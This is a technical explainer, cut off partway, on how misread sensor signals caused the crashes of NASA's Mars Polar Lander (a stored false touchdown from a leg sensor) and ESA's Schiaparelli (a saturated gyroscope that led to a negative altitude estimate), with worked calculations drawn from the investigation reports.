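# Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli: two landers lost to misread sensor signals, and the lessons for AI agents

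## How a robotic lander judges its height and knows it has landed

Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli were robotic spacecraft that crashed while landing on Mars. NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived on 3 December 1999 and probably cut its engines 40 metres above the ground because its software had recorded a momentary signal from a landing leg as a touchdown. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) lander, arrived on 19 October 2016 and fell from about 3.7 kilometres after an overloaded gyroscope led its computer to calculate a negative altitude.

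The cause of Mars Polar Lander's loss is only probable, because the lander sent no data during its descent. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had to work from tests, design documents and the software itself. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (Albee, Battel and colleagues, 2000) called the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling but could not rule out six other explanations, including a landing site too rough to survive. Schiaparelli transmitted data as it fell, so the inquiry reported in ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017) could follow the error almost second by second.

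Mars Polar Lander was meant to spend about 90 days near the planet's south pole, digging into the layered ground and studying Mars's water and climate history. JPL managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. Albee and colleagues put its budget at roughly half that of Mars Pathfinder, NASA's 1997 lander.

Schiaparelli was meant mainly to show that ESA could get a craft through the Martian atmosphere and onto the surface, to prepare for a larger mission then due in 2020. An industrial team led by Thales Alenia Space built it as part of ExoMars, a joint programme of ESA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos, according to Astronomy Now's *ESA says doomed Mars lander succumbed to bad altitude reading*.

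### Landing without help from Earth

Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars landing. On the day Mars Polar Lander arrived, a radio signal took 14 minutes and 4 seconds to travel between Mars and Earth, according to NASA's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Press Kit* (1999). For Schiaparelli the delay was just under 10 minutes, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli's descent to Mars in real time* (2016). The descents took about five and a half minutes and six minutes, respectively. Even if Mars Polar Lander had been transmitting, the news that it had met the atmosphere would have reached California more than eight minutes after the landing was over, and a command in reply would have taken another 14 minutes to get back.

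A spacecraft in open space can respond to most problems by entering safe mode, in which it stops what it is doing, keeps itself powered and waits for instructions. A lander cannot do this during its descent. NASA's *Entry, Descent and Landing of the Mars Polar Lander*, written before the landing, describes turning off the safe-mode software about 12 hours before entry and leaving it off all the way down. From then on, the onboard computer had to handle whatever readings it received from the sensors without stopping to wait for instructions.

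### The landing sequence

Both landers were designed to slow down with a heat shield, then a parachute, then rocket engines. The heat shield removes most of the speed. Mars Polar Lander was due to enter the atmosphere at 6.8 kilometres per second and open its parachute at 493 metres per second, which implies that drag on the capsule would remove over 99 per cent of its kinetic energy before the parachute opened. The parachute slows the craft further, but the Martian air has less than a hundredth of the pressure of Earth's, so no parachute of reasonable size can bring a lander to a safe speed, and rocket engines must slow it the rest of the way.

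In between, the craft drops its heat shield, which gives the radar a clear view of the ground. Later it drops the back shell (the upper half of the capsule) with the parachute attached. The table gives the planned figures for both landers. Those for Mars Polar Lander come from NASA's description. Those for Schiaparelli come mostly from ESA's *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli descent sequence* (2016), with the radar timing from ESA's inquiry and the engine burn time from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

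| Step | Mars Polar Lander | Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6.8 km/s | about 5.8 km/s, 121 km up |
| Parachute opens | 7.3 km up, 493 m/s | 11 km up, about 470 m/s |
| Heat shield drops | 10 s after the parachute opens | 40 s after the parachute opens |
| Radar on | 1.5 s after the legs unfold | 15 s after the heat shield drops |
| Back shell and parachute go | 1.4 km up, 80 m/s | at about 70 m/s |
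| Engines fire | for about 40 s | for about 30 s |
| Engines stop | when a leg touches the ground | about 2 m up |

The main design difference between the two landers was how they were meant to touch down. Mars Polar Lander was supposed to come down on three legs with its engines running and stop them on contact, so it needed to detect the ground by touch. Schiaparelli had no legs. It was supposed to hover briefly at about two metres, cut its thrusters and drop onto a crushable structure on its underside, which ESA compared to the crumple zone of a car. It therefore needed a good estimate of its height until the drop.

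### Three kinds of sensor

A touchdown switch gives a yes-or-no reading. Each of Mars Polar Lander's three legs carried a Hall-effect sensor, which produces a voltage when a magnet moves close to it, and contact with the ground was supposed to trigger it. The software read all three sensors 100 times a second, and a signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines. The software could not wait a second or two to confirm the landing because, as Albee and colleagues explain, the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or they might tip the lander over.

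An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers. The gyroscopes measure how fast the craft is rotating, and the accelerometers measure how hard forces other than gravity are pushing it. Neither measures attitude, the craft's orientation in space. Software has to work that out by adding up small rotations:

new angle = old angle + (rotation rate × time step)

The same principle applies to rotation in three dimensions, though the calculation is more complicated. Schiaparelli's navigation software produced new estimates 100 times a second (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018, *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*). At that rate, a steady turn of 10 degrees per second would add a tenth of a degree to the angle at each step.

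The weakness of this method is that an error in one reading affects every later estimate, because each estimate starts from the one before it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gyroscope reads 10 degrees per second too high for one second and then works perfectly. The estimated angle will stay 10 degrees off, however good the later readings are. Only an outside reference can remove the error, and both craft had used theirs before they reached the atmosphere. Mars Polar Lander took its last fix on the stars about an hour and a half before touchdown, and had to hold its attitude to within 0.15 degrees per axis from then on. A Sun sensor on Schiaparelli's back shell gave its software a starting attitude before entry.

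An attitude error also causes errors in velocity and position. The software uses the direction the craft was pointing at each measurement to calculate velocity from acceleration, and then position from velocity. Aboudan and colleagues report that after the gyroscope overload on Schiaparelli, the computed attitude, velocity and position were all wrong.

Radar is the only sensor of the three that measures distance to the ground. It sends out a radio pulse and times the echo, and from the shift in the echo's frequency it can also work out speed. What it measures is slant range, the distance along the beam. If the craft hangs at an angle, the beam meets the ground at an angle too and the slant range is longer than the altitude. Over flat ground the correction is a line of school trigonometry:

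h = r cos(θ)

Here h is the altitude, r is the slant range and θ is the tilt of the beam from the vertical. For an illustrative slant range of 2,000 metres, the altitude is 2,000 metres with no tilt, about 1,880 metres at 20 degrees and 1,000 metres at 60 degrees. Small tilt errors have little effect near the vertical. If the true tilt is zero, an error of 3 degrees changes the calculated altitude by less than 3 metres. Past 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so at 120 degrees the same slant range gives an altitude of minus 1,000 metres.

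No real echo could produce that last case, because a beam tilted more than 90 degrees from straight down points at the sky and nothing comes back. But the formula takes θ from the IMU's running total and r from the radar, and multiplies without checking either input, so an error in the attitude estimate makes the altitude wrong even when the radar reading is correct.

Radar measurements can also be wrong over sloping ground. Mars Polar Lander's radar used broad beams, and its software calculated speed as if the ground below were level. Albee and colleagues calculated that each degree of slope would leave the lander drifting sideways about 0.2 metres per second faster than its software estimated. They thought this unlikely to have caused the loss, because most of the landing area was flat enough.

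### From an estimate to a step that nobody can undo

Flight software divides a descent into modes. Each mode has its own calculations and its own condition to test, usually whether a number has crossed a threshold. When the condition is met, the computer commands the next step and enters the next mode.

Schiaparelli used several kinds of condition to trigger its landing steps. Its parachute opened when the accelerometers measured a certain deceleration, and a timer dropped the heat shield 40 seconds later. The lander released its back shell and parachute when its estimated altitude fell below a limit calculated on board. Its thrusters stopped when an energy figure, which combined estimated altitude with vertical speed, fell below a preset value. The first two steps relied on a direct measurement and a clock, but the last two relied on an altitude estimate calculated from a radar reading and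 the lander's rotation, added up over several minutes. Those last two steps also removed the lander's support, first from the parachute and then from the thrusters.

Most of the steps are also irreversible. Small explosive charges release the heat shield and the back shell, and a lander cannot recover its parachute after releasing it. An engine shutdown can in principle be reversed, but neither craft had software to detect a mistaken shutdown and restart the engines in time.

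Albee and colleagues describe the software's job as providing "triggers to open gates", and they found that most phases of Mars Polar Lander's descent had only one such trigger. They accepted that simplicity can justify a design without backups for a flight of a few minutes, but they thought modest changes would have let the lander survive some single faults. Their stated worry was largely that a trigger would fail to arrive, leaving the gate closed and stopping the sequence. Both landers seem to have had the opposite problem, a gate that opened too soon. Adding a second trigger that can open the gate by itself helps against a missing signal, but it also adds another way for the gate to open early. Requiring two signals to agree makes early opening less likely, but the gate then stays closed if either signal is missing.

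### Names for the faults and the safeguards

Engineers use a small set of terms for the ways sensor readings go wrong and what to do about them, and describing the two accidents requires most of those terms.

A *transient* is a false signal that lasts only milliseconds, like the click from a loudspeaker when a refrigerator switches on. The usual defence is to read the sensor again a moment later. This works if the transient has ended by the second reading, but the wait is awkward with a 50-millisecond deadline.

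A sensor is *saturated* when the true quantity exceeds the largest value the sensor can report. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows 150 for anyone heavier. The limit for Schiaparelli's gyroscope was about 187.5 degrees per second, or roughly half a turn per second. A saturated reading shows only that the true rate is at least that high, so a running total that treats the reading as exact is unreliable.

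A *stored state* is a software variable that keeps a conclusion from an earlier sensor reading until something resets it. A lander's software needs stored states, for example to keep a record that the parachute is already open. They become dangerous when conditions change and nothing resets the variable.

A *plausibility check*, or sanity check, tests whether a value is physically possible given what else is known. For example, a garden thermometer that shows 400 degrees is clearly broken, even without a second thermometer to compare it with. A negative height above ground also fails the check if the craft is still in flight.

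A *consistency check* compares two sources that should agree. A cook who doubts the oven's display can put a thermometer inside. If the two readings differ by 40 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the check alone does not show which.

Finding out which is part of *FDIR* (failure detection, isolation and recovery), the process of noticing a fault, identifying the faulty part and carrying on safely. A driver does all three when they see the oil light come on, find that the oil level and pressure are normal, conclude that the light is faulty and drive on to a garage.

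A *fallback* is what a system does after it rejects a reading. It is easy to write a check and forget the fallback. Mars Polar Lander had a consistency check on its radar, separate from the leg problem. The software would accept the first radar measurement of velocity only if it was close enough to the velocity that the IMU had been tracking since before entry. This was a sensible way to keep out a bad radar reading, but if the IMU estimate had been badly wrong, the check would have rejected every good one. Engineers noticed this in the month before landing and loosened the threshold to make it less likely. Albee and colleagues found no logic for what to do if the rejections continued, and they judged it extremely unlikely that the craft could have landed without its radar.

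## Mars Polar Lander: a leg signal stored until the engines could be cut

Mars Polar Lander flew to Mars with its three legs folded. They swung out at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement tended to set off the touchdown sensors for a few hundredths of a second at most. A false signal at that height did no immediate harm because the descent engines had not started, but the software could store the signal for the next minute and then cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

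### Three routines and six variables

The touchdown monitor, the program that read the leg sensors, had three routines. START ran once, about 12 minutes before the lander was due to reach an altitude of 40 metres. EXECUTE then ran 100 times a second, checking the legs one at a time. ENABLE ran once, when the radar measured 40 metres, and from then on a touchdown signal could stop the engines. The routines shared six variables.

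| Variable | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| TouchdownMonitor | started, not started | whether the monitor is running |
| Current | true, false | the newest reading from a leg's sensor |
| Last | true, false | the reading before it, 10 milliseconds older |
| IndicatorState | true, false | whether the leg has signalled touchdown twice in a row |
| IndicatorHealth | good, failed | whether the monitor trusts that leg's sensor |
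| EventEnabled | yes, no | whether a touchdown signal may stop the engines |

Albee and colleagues published the logic as a flow diagram. For a single leg, and leaving out a branch for errors on the computer's input card, it comes down to this:

```
START (once, about 12 minutes before 40 m)
    IndicatorHealth  = GOOD
    IndicatorState   = FALSE
    EventEnabled     = NO
    TouchdownMonitor = STARTED

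EXECUTE (every 10 ms while the monitor is started)
    Last    = Current
    Current = reading from the leg sensor
    [ IndicatorState = FALSE ]   <- missing on Mars Polar Lander
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
        IndicatorState = TRUE
    if IndicatorState is TRUE
       and IndicatorHealth is GOOD
       and EventEnabled is YES:
        cut the engines
        TouchdownMonitor = NOT STARTED
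        EventEnabled     = NO

ENABLE (once, when the radar measures 40 m)
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
        IndicatorHealth = FAILED
    EventEnabled = YES
```

Requiring two consecutive readings gave some protection against transients, because a signal that appeared in only one reading could not set IndicatorState to TRUE. But once two readings had set it to TRUE, it stayed TRUE. Only the START routine set it to FALSE, and START had finished several minutes before the lander reached the atmosphere.

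### From 1,500 metres to 40 metres

Suppose one leg produces a transient signal as it unfolds, long enough to cover two readings. The table shows that leg's variables up to when EXECUTE first runs after ENABLE.

| | Legs unfold, about 1,500 m | Transient has faded | First pass after 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| TouchdownMonitor | STARTED | STARTED | STARTED |
| Last, Current | TRUE, TRUE | FALSE, FALSE | FALSE, FALSE |
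| IndicatorState | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| IndicatorHealth | GOOD | GOOD | GOOD |
| EventEnabled | NO | NO | YES |
| Result | nothing happens | nothing happens | engines stop |
| *IndicatorState with the missing line* | *TRUE* | *FALSE* | *FALSE* |

The legs finished unfolding 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry, and the lander was due to reach an altitude of 40 metres about 63 seconds later. At 100 passes a second, that makes roughly 6,300 passes for each leg, though the board's report doesn't give this figure. On almost all of them the sensor correctly showed no contact, so the program skipped the step that sets IndicatorState to TRUE. But it had no step to set IndicatorState back to FALSE, so a TRUE stored earlier remained.

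ENABLE tested for bad sensors. If a leg's two latest readings both showed touchdown at 40 metres, the sensor had to be wrong, since no leg could be on the ground yet, and the monitor would ignore that leg for the rest of the descent. The test was sensible, but it checked only the current readings, and by 40 metres the sensor was working properly again. The false touchdown was still stored in IndicatorState, which the test did not check. The leg passed, ENABLE set EventEnabled to YES, and all the conditions for cutting the engines were met on the next pass of EXECUTE, at most a hundredth of a second later.

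A sensor stuck at TRUE all the way from 1,500 metres would have failed the health test, and the lander would have relied on its other two legs. Engineers had tried that case on the ground, and the software handled it correctly. A brief misfire was more dangerous than this lasting fault because the test did not catch a sensor that misfired for 25 milliseconds and then recovered.

The team working on NASA's next lander of this type, then due to fly in 2001, corrected the fault with one line of code, which sets IndicatorState to FALSE on every pass, once every 10 milliseconds, just before the program compares the two latest readings. IndicatorState then depends only on those two readings, not on earlier ones. The correction would not have slowed the response to a real landing, because a leg's sensor stays on once the lander is on the ground. The program sets IndicatorState and cuts the engines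 on the same pass that it finds two TRUE readings.

### Why the software read the legs so early

The lander's requirements called for sampling the touchdown sensors from before entry, even though nobody needed the readings until the last few seconds. Sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused problems on earlier missions, and starting early was meant to keep the load constant. The same requirement barred the software from using the readings until 12 metres above the ground, a height the project later raised to 40, but this restriction never reached the software specification. Albee and colleagues thought in hindsight that the monitor should not have sampled the legs at all before 40 metres, by which time the transients would have been over.

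The 40-metre threshold matches the lowest altitude at which the radar worked. To save money and weight, its designers used each antenna for both sending and receiving. An echo from 40 metres returns in about a quarter of a microsecond, and the radar could not switch from sending to receiving fast enough to detect anything closer. Mars Pathfinder's related radar had two antennas and could measure down to the surface. Mars Polar Lander switched its radar off at 40 metres and immediately turned on the touchdown check. That is probably why the project raised the threshold from 12 metres. With the higher threshold, a false touchdown would stop the engines more than three times as high as under the original plan.

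The engines had to be cut within 50 milliseconds of contact. A slightly tilted lander touches with one leg first, so the monitor could not wait for a second leg to confirm the touchdown. The sensors on the other two legs served only as backups in case the first leg's sensor was dead. This protected the lander against a missed touchdown, but it also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could be mistaken for contact.

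Waiting for two TRUE readings used up a good part of the time limit. The leg can touch down at any point between readings, so the second TRUE reading comes 10 to 20 milliseconds after contact, by a calculation that the board did not publish. That leaves as little as 30 milliseconds for everything else, including closing the engine valves. Requiring more consecutive readings would have screened out longer transients but delayed the engine cutoff.

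### How long a false signal had to last

Whether a transient got past the rule of two readings depended on its length and, for some lengths, on luck. Take an unbroken transient that lasts d milliseconds. The first reading to fall inside it comes x milliseconds after it starts, where x can be anything from 0 to 10 with equal chance. The next reading comes at x + 10, and the transient sets IndicatorState to TRUE only if it is still there at that moment, which means that x must be no more than d − 10. Below 10 milliseconds this never happens, and from 20 milliseconds it always does. In between,

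chance of a false touchdown = (d − 10) / 10

Albee and colleagues give the same three ranges and describe the middle one only as a possibility. Their analysis does not include the formula, which assumes that the readings are randomly timed.

Tests on a development model and on Mars Polar Lander's own legs produced transient signals with mean durations between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Six tests produced no transient, but those tests showed signs of a faulty sensor or leg. In most of the tests, the transients would have caused an early engine shutdown.

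However, the development model had unfolded its legs many times, and wear might have changed its behaviour. Mars Polar Lander's legs had unfolded only twice before the descent to Mars. The investigators therefore tested the 2001 lander, unfolding all three of its legs twice in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those of the real descent. The table shows the durations they measured, along with the chances from the formula.

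| | Leg at 0° | Leg at 120° | Leg at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: duration | 12 ms | 26.5 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Test 1: chance of a false touchdown | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Test 2: duration | 16 ms | 12 ms | 25 ms |
| Test 2: chance of a false touchdown | 60% | 20% | 100% |

A signal from one leg is enough to cut the engines, so both tests would certainly have done so. The board also counted the 16-millisecond transient as a trigger, although by its own ranges it might or might not have been one. The result is the same either way, because the 25-millisecond transient on another leg was sufficient.

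Albee and colleagues called it "almost a certainty" that at least one of Mars Polar Lander's legs had left a false touchdown in the software. The tests on the 2001 lander alone support a slightly weaker claim. The six chances in the table average 50 per cent. If each of Mars Polar Lander's three legs had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of at least one false touchdown would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. That figure is not very reliable, because there were only six measurements and the legs may not have behaved independently. The board also drew on many earlier tests, which mostly supported the same conclusion, so a chance of about 90 per cent or higher seems fair.

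### The last 40 metres

At 40 metres the lander should have been descending at about 13 metres per second, with its engines still slowing it towards a touchdown speed of 2.4. Without engines it would have sped up under Martian gravity, which is about three-eighths as strong as Earth's, or 3.7 metres per second squared. Ignoring the thin air, the speed at the ground follows from the school formula for a falling body:

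v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6 metres per second

Albee and colleagues give the impact speed as 22 metres per second in one passage and about 20 in another. The calculation supports the higher figure. The fall would have taken a little over two seconds, and the lander would have hit the ground with about 80 times the energy of a normal touchdown, roughly the energy of a 24-metre fall on Earth. The board concluded that the lander could not have survived.

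The lander had no software for restarting the engines, and such software would have had only those two seconds to detect the mistake and act. The monitor stopped running as soon as it cut the engines.

### How certain the cause is

All of this evidence comes from the ground. The lander's signal stopped as planned about 12 minutes before the expected landing, when the craft turned to face the atmosphere and its antenna pointed away from Earth. The project had chosen not to transmit data during the descent because its rule was to spend resources only on what directly helped the lander reach the surface safely. Albee and colleagues found this defensible for a single mission but not for a programme with more landers to come, since the loss gave the next team no clues. Casani (2000), the board's chairman, told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that no flight data corroborated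 an early shutdown.

Early shutdown could have caused the loss only if the software behaved as the flow diagram shows, at least one leg produced a long enough transient signal, and the lander reached 40 metres in working order.

There is almost no doubt about the software's behaviour, because an engineer triggered the fault by accident. During a test run on the 2001 lander, he pressed a button that simulated touchdown, realised it was too early and released it. Later in the run, the engines received the command to stop, and analysing the test revealed the flaw. The transient signal very likely occurred, for the reasons given above. But nobody can test whether Mars Polar Lander was still working when it reached 40 metres.

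The board wrote in its summary that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but in the chapter on the software it called an early shutdown likely, assuming the lander was still healthy when its powered descent began. The chapter's wording better reflects what the tests can support.

Albee and colleagues examined 33 possible failures and rated seven plausible, including early shutdown. They rated a failure plausible if nothing in the design, tests or flight data gave grounds to exclude it, however unlikely it was. The seven therefore included a micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield, which the board thought improbable.

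Some rival explanations are that the lander might have come down on a steep slope or a rock, or that its parachute might have settled on top of it. A stored false touchdown signal would have made the lander crash before any of these hazards mattered, so these explanations work only if none of the three legs produced one. They were also fairly unlikely. Dangerous slopes were confined to part of a crater that took up 5 to 10 per cent of the target area, and simulations gave about a 1 per cent chance that the back shell and parachute landed close enough to touch the lander.

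Loss of control during the powered descent is harder to dismiss. The engines had no throttle and regulated their thrust by pulsing on and off. Engineers had relied on simplified models to predict how the pulses, the sloshing fuel and the steering would affect one another. Fuel could also drift from one tank to the other and unbalance the lander. Albee and colleagues were not worried by any single simplification, but they thought that all of them together might have used up the control margin. They could not estimate how likely this was. If the lander was tumbling at 500 metres, it would have crashed regardless of what its leg software had stored.

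Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled to Mars on the same carrier stage as the lander. They were supposed to separate from it just before entry and hit the ground about 60 kilometres from the landing site, but neither ever sent a signal. A fault in the lander's leg software cannot explain the loss of the probes, but if the carrier stage failed to release the lander, that could explain all three losses, because the probes could not have separated either.

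Albee and colleagues examined this possibility at length and could not rule it out, but they judged it unlikely. The circuits that fired the separation charges had all passed their tests before launch. Nobody, however, had ever put a complete, powered probe through an impact test, although each one had to survive hitting the ground at about 200 metres per second. That makes separate causes for the loss of the lander and the probes more plausible than they first appear.

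The later history of the design gives only weak support to either side. NASA's Phoenix mission reused the 2001 lander and landed successfully in 2008. According to NASA (2008), the Phoenix team first corrected all the weaknesses that the investigations had identified, then found and dealt with more than a dozen other potential problems. The landing showed that the repaired design could land, but not which of the repairs Mars Polar Lander had needed. The number of problems is a reason to keep some doubt about the official cause.

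### The search for the wreck

Nobody has found the wreck, which might help to settle the matter. A back shell lying some way from the lander would suggest that the craft had reached its powered descent, the part of the argument that ground tests cannot confirm.

Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter already at the planet, began photographing the area on 16 December 1999. In its sharpest images each pixel covered 1.5 metres, so the lander would have filled one or two pixels and the parachute three or four, out of nearly 150 million. Albee and colleagues report that three organisations searched the images without a conclusive result.

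In May 2005 the camera's team announced that old images might show the lander. The images contained a bright patch that resembled a parachute and a pale dot inside a dark area that the engines might have swept clear of dust. After months of trying, the team got a sharper picture of the spot on 27 September. According to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005), the bright patch was the sunlit side of a small hill, and the pale dot was a pixel of camera noise.

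The search then passed to HiRISE, a more powerful camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. According to the caption of one HiRISE search image, dust and ice have probably covered the debris. The caption also gives a different version of the accident, in which the lander cut its parachute loose hundreds of feet up. In the board's reconstruction, the parachute was long gone by then, and the engines stopped instead.

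By February 2012 the camera had still not found the lander, and Lakdawalla (2012), in *Discouraging the search for Mars Polar Lander*, advised volunteers against combing through single images for it. She pointed to the Phoenix site, where two polar winters had hidden the parachute and the dark marks around the hardware, even though that lander had arrived intact and its location was known. Mars Polar Lander had been through more than six Martian years by then, and the ground around it is rougher and full of shapes that look like a lander. The target area was also large. In November 1999 planners expected a landing within an ellipse that extended 138 kilometres from its centre along the flight path and 5.4 kilometres to either side.

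Lakdawalla thought the back shell was the only piece anyone could still hope to recognise. Alfred McEwen, who led the HiRISE team, had written in 2010 that after one polar winter the camera's images showed only very subtle hints of the Phoenix landing. Lakdawalla added that if Phoenix had failed, anyone searching a large target area for it after such a winter would have struggled to identify the site or to tell whether the landing had succeeded.

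## Schiaparelli: from a saturated gyroscope to a negative altitude

Schiaparelli left much better evidence than Mars Polar Lander. A day after the crash, a NASA orbiter photographed a new dark spot, about 15 by 40 metres, where the lander had hit the ground, and the parachute about a kilometre to the south. Because the link was slow, the lander sent only ten attitude estimates and one position estimate a second during its descent, but that was enough to reconstruct the chain of events. Within five weeks engineers had reproduced the lander's behaviour in computer simulations, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

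The table uses the times ESA's inquiry published, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Aboudan and colleagues give slightly different times for some events and put the release of the back shell three seconds earlier.

| Time (UTC) | What the lander did | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Fired its parachute | Attitude roughly correct |
| about 1 s later | Swung hard enough to saturate one gyroscope | Attitude wrong by about 165° |
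| 14:46:03 | Dropped its heat shield | Nothing new, because a timer gave the command |
| 14:46:19 | Switched on its radar | Altitude below zero, in conflict with the IMU-based estimate |
| 14:46:46 | Kept descending normally on its parachute | Consistency check timed out, radar accepted |
| 14:46:49 | Released its back shell and parachute | Altitude below the limit for release |
| 14:46:51 | Started its thrusters | Energy already below the cutoff threshold |
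| 14:46:54 | Stopped its thrusters, about 3.7 km up | Landing complete |
| 14:47:28 | Hit the ground at about 150 m/s | |

### One second under the parachute

The parachute took about a second to open, at just over twice the speed of sound. When a canopy opens this fast, its area grows and shrinks, and the pull on the lander changes with it. Aboudan and colleagues found a first peak in the force about 0.6 seconds after the parachute fired and a second about 0.4 seconds later. They suggest that the first peak tilted the lander and the second then swung it round faster. Schiaparelli rocked back and forth about 2.5 times a second, more violently than the engineers had expected from their parachute models. Around one axis, its rotation rate passed the gyroscope's limit of about 187.5 degrees per second.

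The IMU signalled this by raising a saturation flag. As long as the flag stayed up, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning at exactly the limit. That is a reasonable stopgap for a few milliseconds, since nothing better is available. But the flag stayed up for about a second. Engineers had believed its persistence time was 15 milliseconds, a figure that nobody had measured on the unit. During that second the lander swung one way and then the other, while the software added up a steady turn in one direction:

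187.5 degrees per second × 1 second = 187.5 degrees

With the expected persistence time, the same sum is harmless:

187.5 degrees per second × 0.015 seconds ≈ 2.8 degrees

At 100 updates a second, the flag affected about 100 readings, and each one turned the estimated attitude by nearly 2 degrees. A flag lasting 15 milliseconds would have affected one or two readings and turned the estimate by between 2 and 4 degrees, which would have been harmless.

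ESA's inquiry put the actual error at about 165 degrees, a little less than 187.5. The inquiry does not explain the gap, but the lander's real motion could account for it. For a regular swing, the largest angle follows from the peak rate and the frequency:

largest angle = peak rate / (2π × frequency) = 187.5 / (2π × 2.5) ≈ 12 degrees

The true peak was somewhat higher than 187.5, so the lander probably swung a little more than 12 degrees to either side, or about 24 degrees from one end of a swing to the other. If it ended the second about 24 degrees further round in the direction the software was counting, the error would be 187.5 − 24, or about 164 degrees. A flag that lasted 0.88 seconds instead of a full second would produce the same error, and the published figures are too rounded to distinguish between these explanations.

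The frequency also shows that for most of that second, the lander was either turning more slowly than the saturation limit or turning the other way. At 2.5 swings a second, it turned in any one direction for only 0.2 seconds at a time, and it exceeded the limit for only part of that. This holds even if there were several saturations in quick succession, which the inquiry allows there may have been.

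Nobody knows exactly how fast Schiaparelli turned, because the one instrument that measured the rotation directly was saturated. To reconstruct the flight, Aboudan and colleagues had to estimate the rotation during the missing second from the parachute's pull and the rest of the data. For the period when the parachute was opening, they set the uncertainty in the rotation rate around that axis to 10 degrees per second, a thousand times its normal value.

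The two accounts name the saturated axis differently. The inquiry describes a pitch rate around the Z axis and Aboudan and colleagues describe a yaw rate around the X axis, but these are the same rotation. The inquiry used a reference frame in which X runs along the lander's axis of symmetry, while the navigation software used one in which Z does, so the sideways axis called Z in the first frame is called X in the second.

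### A working sensor

ESA's inquiry concluded that the IMU had worked as built and that the violent motion was real. Investigators tested how such a unit behaves above its limit and under sudden changes of rotation harsher than anything in its original tests, and it worked normally. They also checked the gyroscope readings against the IMU's accelerometers. The IMU sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so any rotation in flight also accelerated it. The rotation calculated from the accelerometer readings agreed well with the gyroscope readings.

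The instrument was therefore healthy even with its long persistence time, and the fault was in how the navigation software used the flag. The inquiry judged that the landing would probably have succeeded with a persistence time of 15 milliseconds.

Once the flag cleared, the gyroscope readings were usable again. The swinging died down to less than 3 degrees, and the software tracked these small movements correctly. But it added them to an attitude estimate that was about 165 degrees wrong, so the error remained, as the false touchdown signal had in Mars Polar Lander's software.

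For almost a minute the error had no visible effect. The lander descended under its parachute at a normal speed and dropped its heat shield on schedule. The attitude error began to matter when the radar came on.

### From a wrong angle to a negative altitude

Schiaparelli's radar had four beams. One pointed along the lander's axis of symmetry, so it pointed straight down if the lander hung upright. The other three were spaced evenly around it, each angled 20 degrees away, according to *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022). The radar worked properly from the start. At 14:46:38 the central beam measured a slant range of 4,764 metres. Aboudan and colleagues compared all four beams and calculated that the lander was then about 5 degrees off vertical and 4,756 metres above the ground.

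The onboard software did not use the four beams to find the tilt but relied on the IMU. Neither investigation published the altitude that the software obtained, but the slant-range formula gives a good idea of it. With the tilt off by 165 degrees and the lander hanging straight,

h = r cos(θ) = 4,764 × cos(165°) ≈ −4,600 metres

The lander was really tilted 5 degrees, so its estimated tilt could have been anywhere from 160 to 170 degrees, which changes the result by little more than 100 metres either way. With an attitude error of 2.8 degrees, the same calculation would have been off by about 6 metres.

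The inquiry describes the estimated altitude as negative and very big. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* instead reported that the software had placed the lander several metres below the surface. The BBC's figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. At a slant range of 4,764 metres, the software would have had to estimate a tilt of 90.06 degrees to get a depth of 5 metres, and the error was far from that.

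Before the inquiry reported, one contributor to *Schiaparelli Incident Investigation*, a thread on a mailing list about system safety, thought the negative altitude looked like an overflow. In an overflow, a number grows too large for the space that a program reserves for it and reappears with a minus sign. This was a fair guess from the little that ESA had released, but the inquiry found no sign of it. The computer multiplied correctly but used the wrong angle.

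The software did contain a sign error. When the gyroscope saturated, the software had to give the assumed rate a direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. The specification was incomplete on this point, the model of the navigation algorithm used the wrong sign, and a subcontractor copied the mistake into the flight software. Tests after the crash showed that the lander would have been lost even with the correct sign, probably because attitude errors of −165 and +165 degrees both turn the lander almost upside down and have the same cosine, −0.97.

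### The consistency check and its override

Schiaparelli's software did detect that something was wrong. When the radar came on, the software first ran a consistency check, which compared the radar's altitude and velocity with the values it had been tracking with the IMU. If the two agreed, the software would start using the radar for navigation.

The radar-based and IMU-based estimates did not agree. The attitude error had made the radar-based altitude negative and had also corrupted the velocity and position that the software tracked with the IMU.

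A rough calculation, which the inquiry does not contain, shows how bad the IMU side must have been. A lander that descends steadily under a parachute has no net acceleration. Its accelerometers register only the parachute's upward pull of 3.7 metres per second squared. The software adds gravity, and with the right attitude the two cancel out. With the attitude 165 degrees off, the pull seems to point mostly downward, and gravity adds to it:

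3.7 + 3.7 × cos(15°) ≈ 7.3 metres per second squared

By this calculation, the estimated descent speed grew by 7.3 metres per second every second, while the real speed stayed at about 79 metres per second. Over the roughly 54 seconds before the radar came on, this would have added nearly 400 metres per second to the estimated speed and put the estimated descent at about 15 kilometres. The parachute had opened only about 11 kilometres up, so the IMU-based altitude had probably gone below zero before the radar came on. The calculation leaves out the hard braking of the first few seconds, which would most likely have made the estimate worse.

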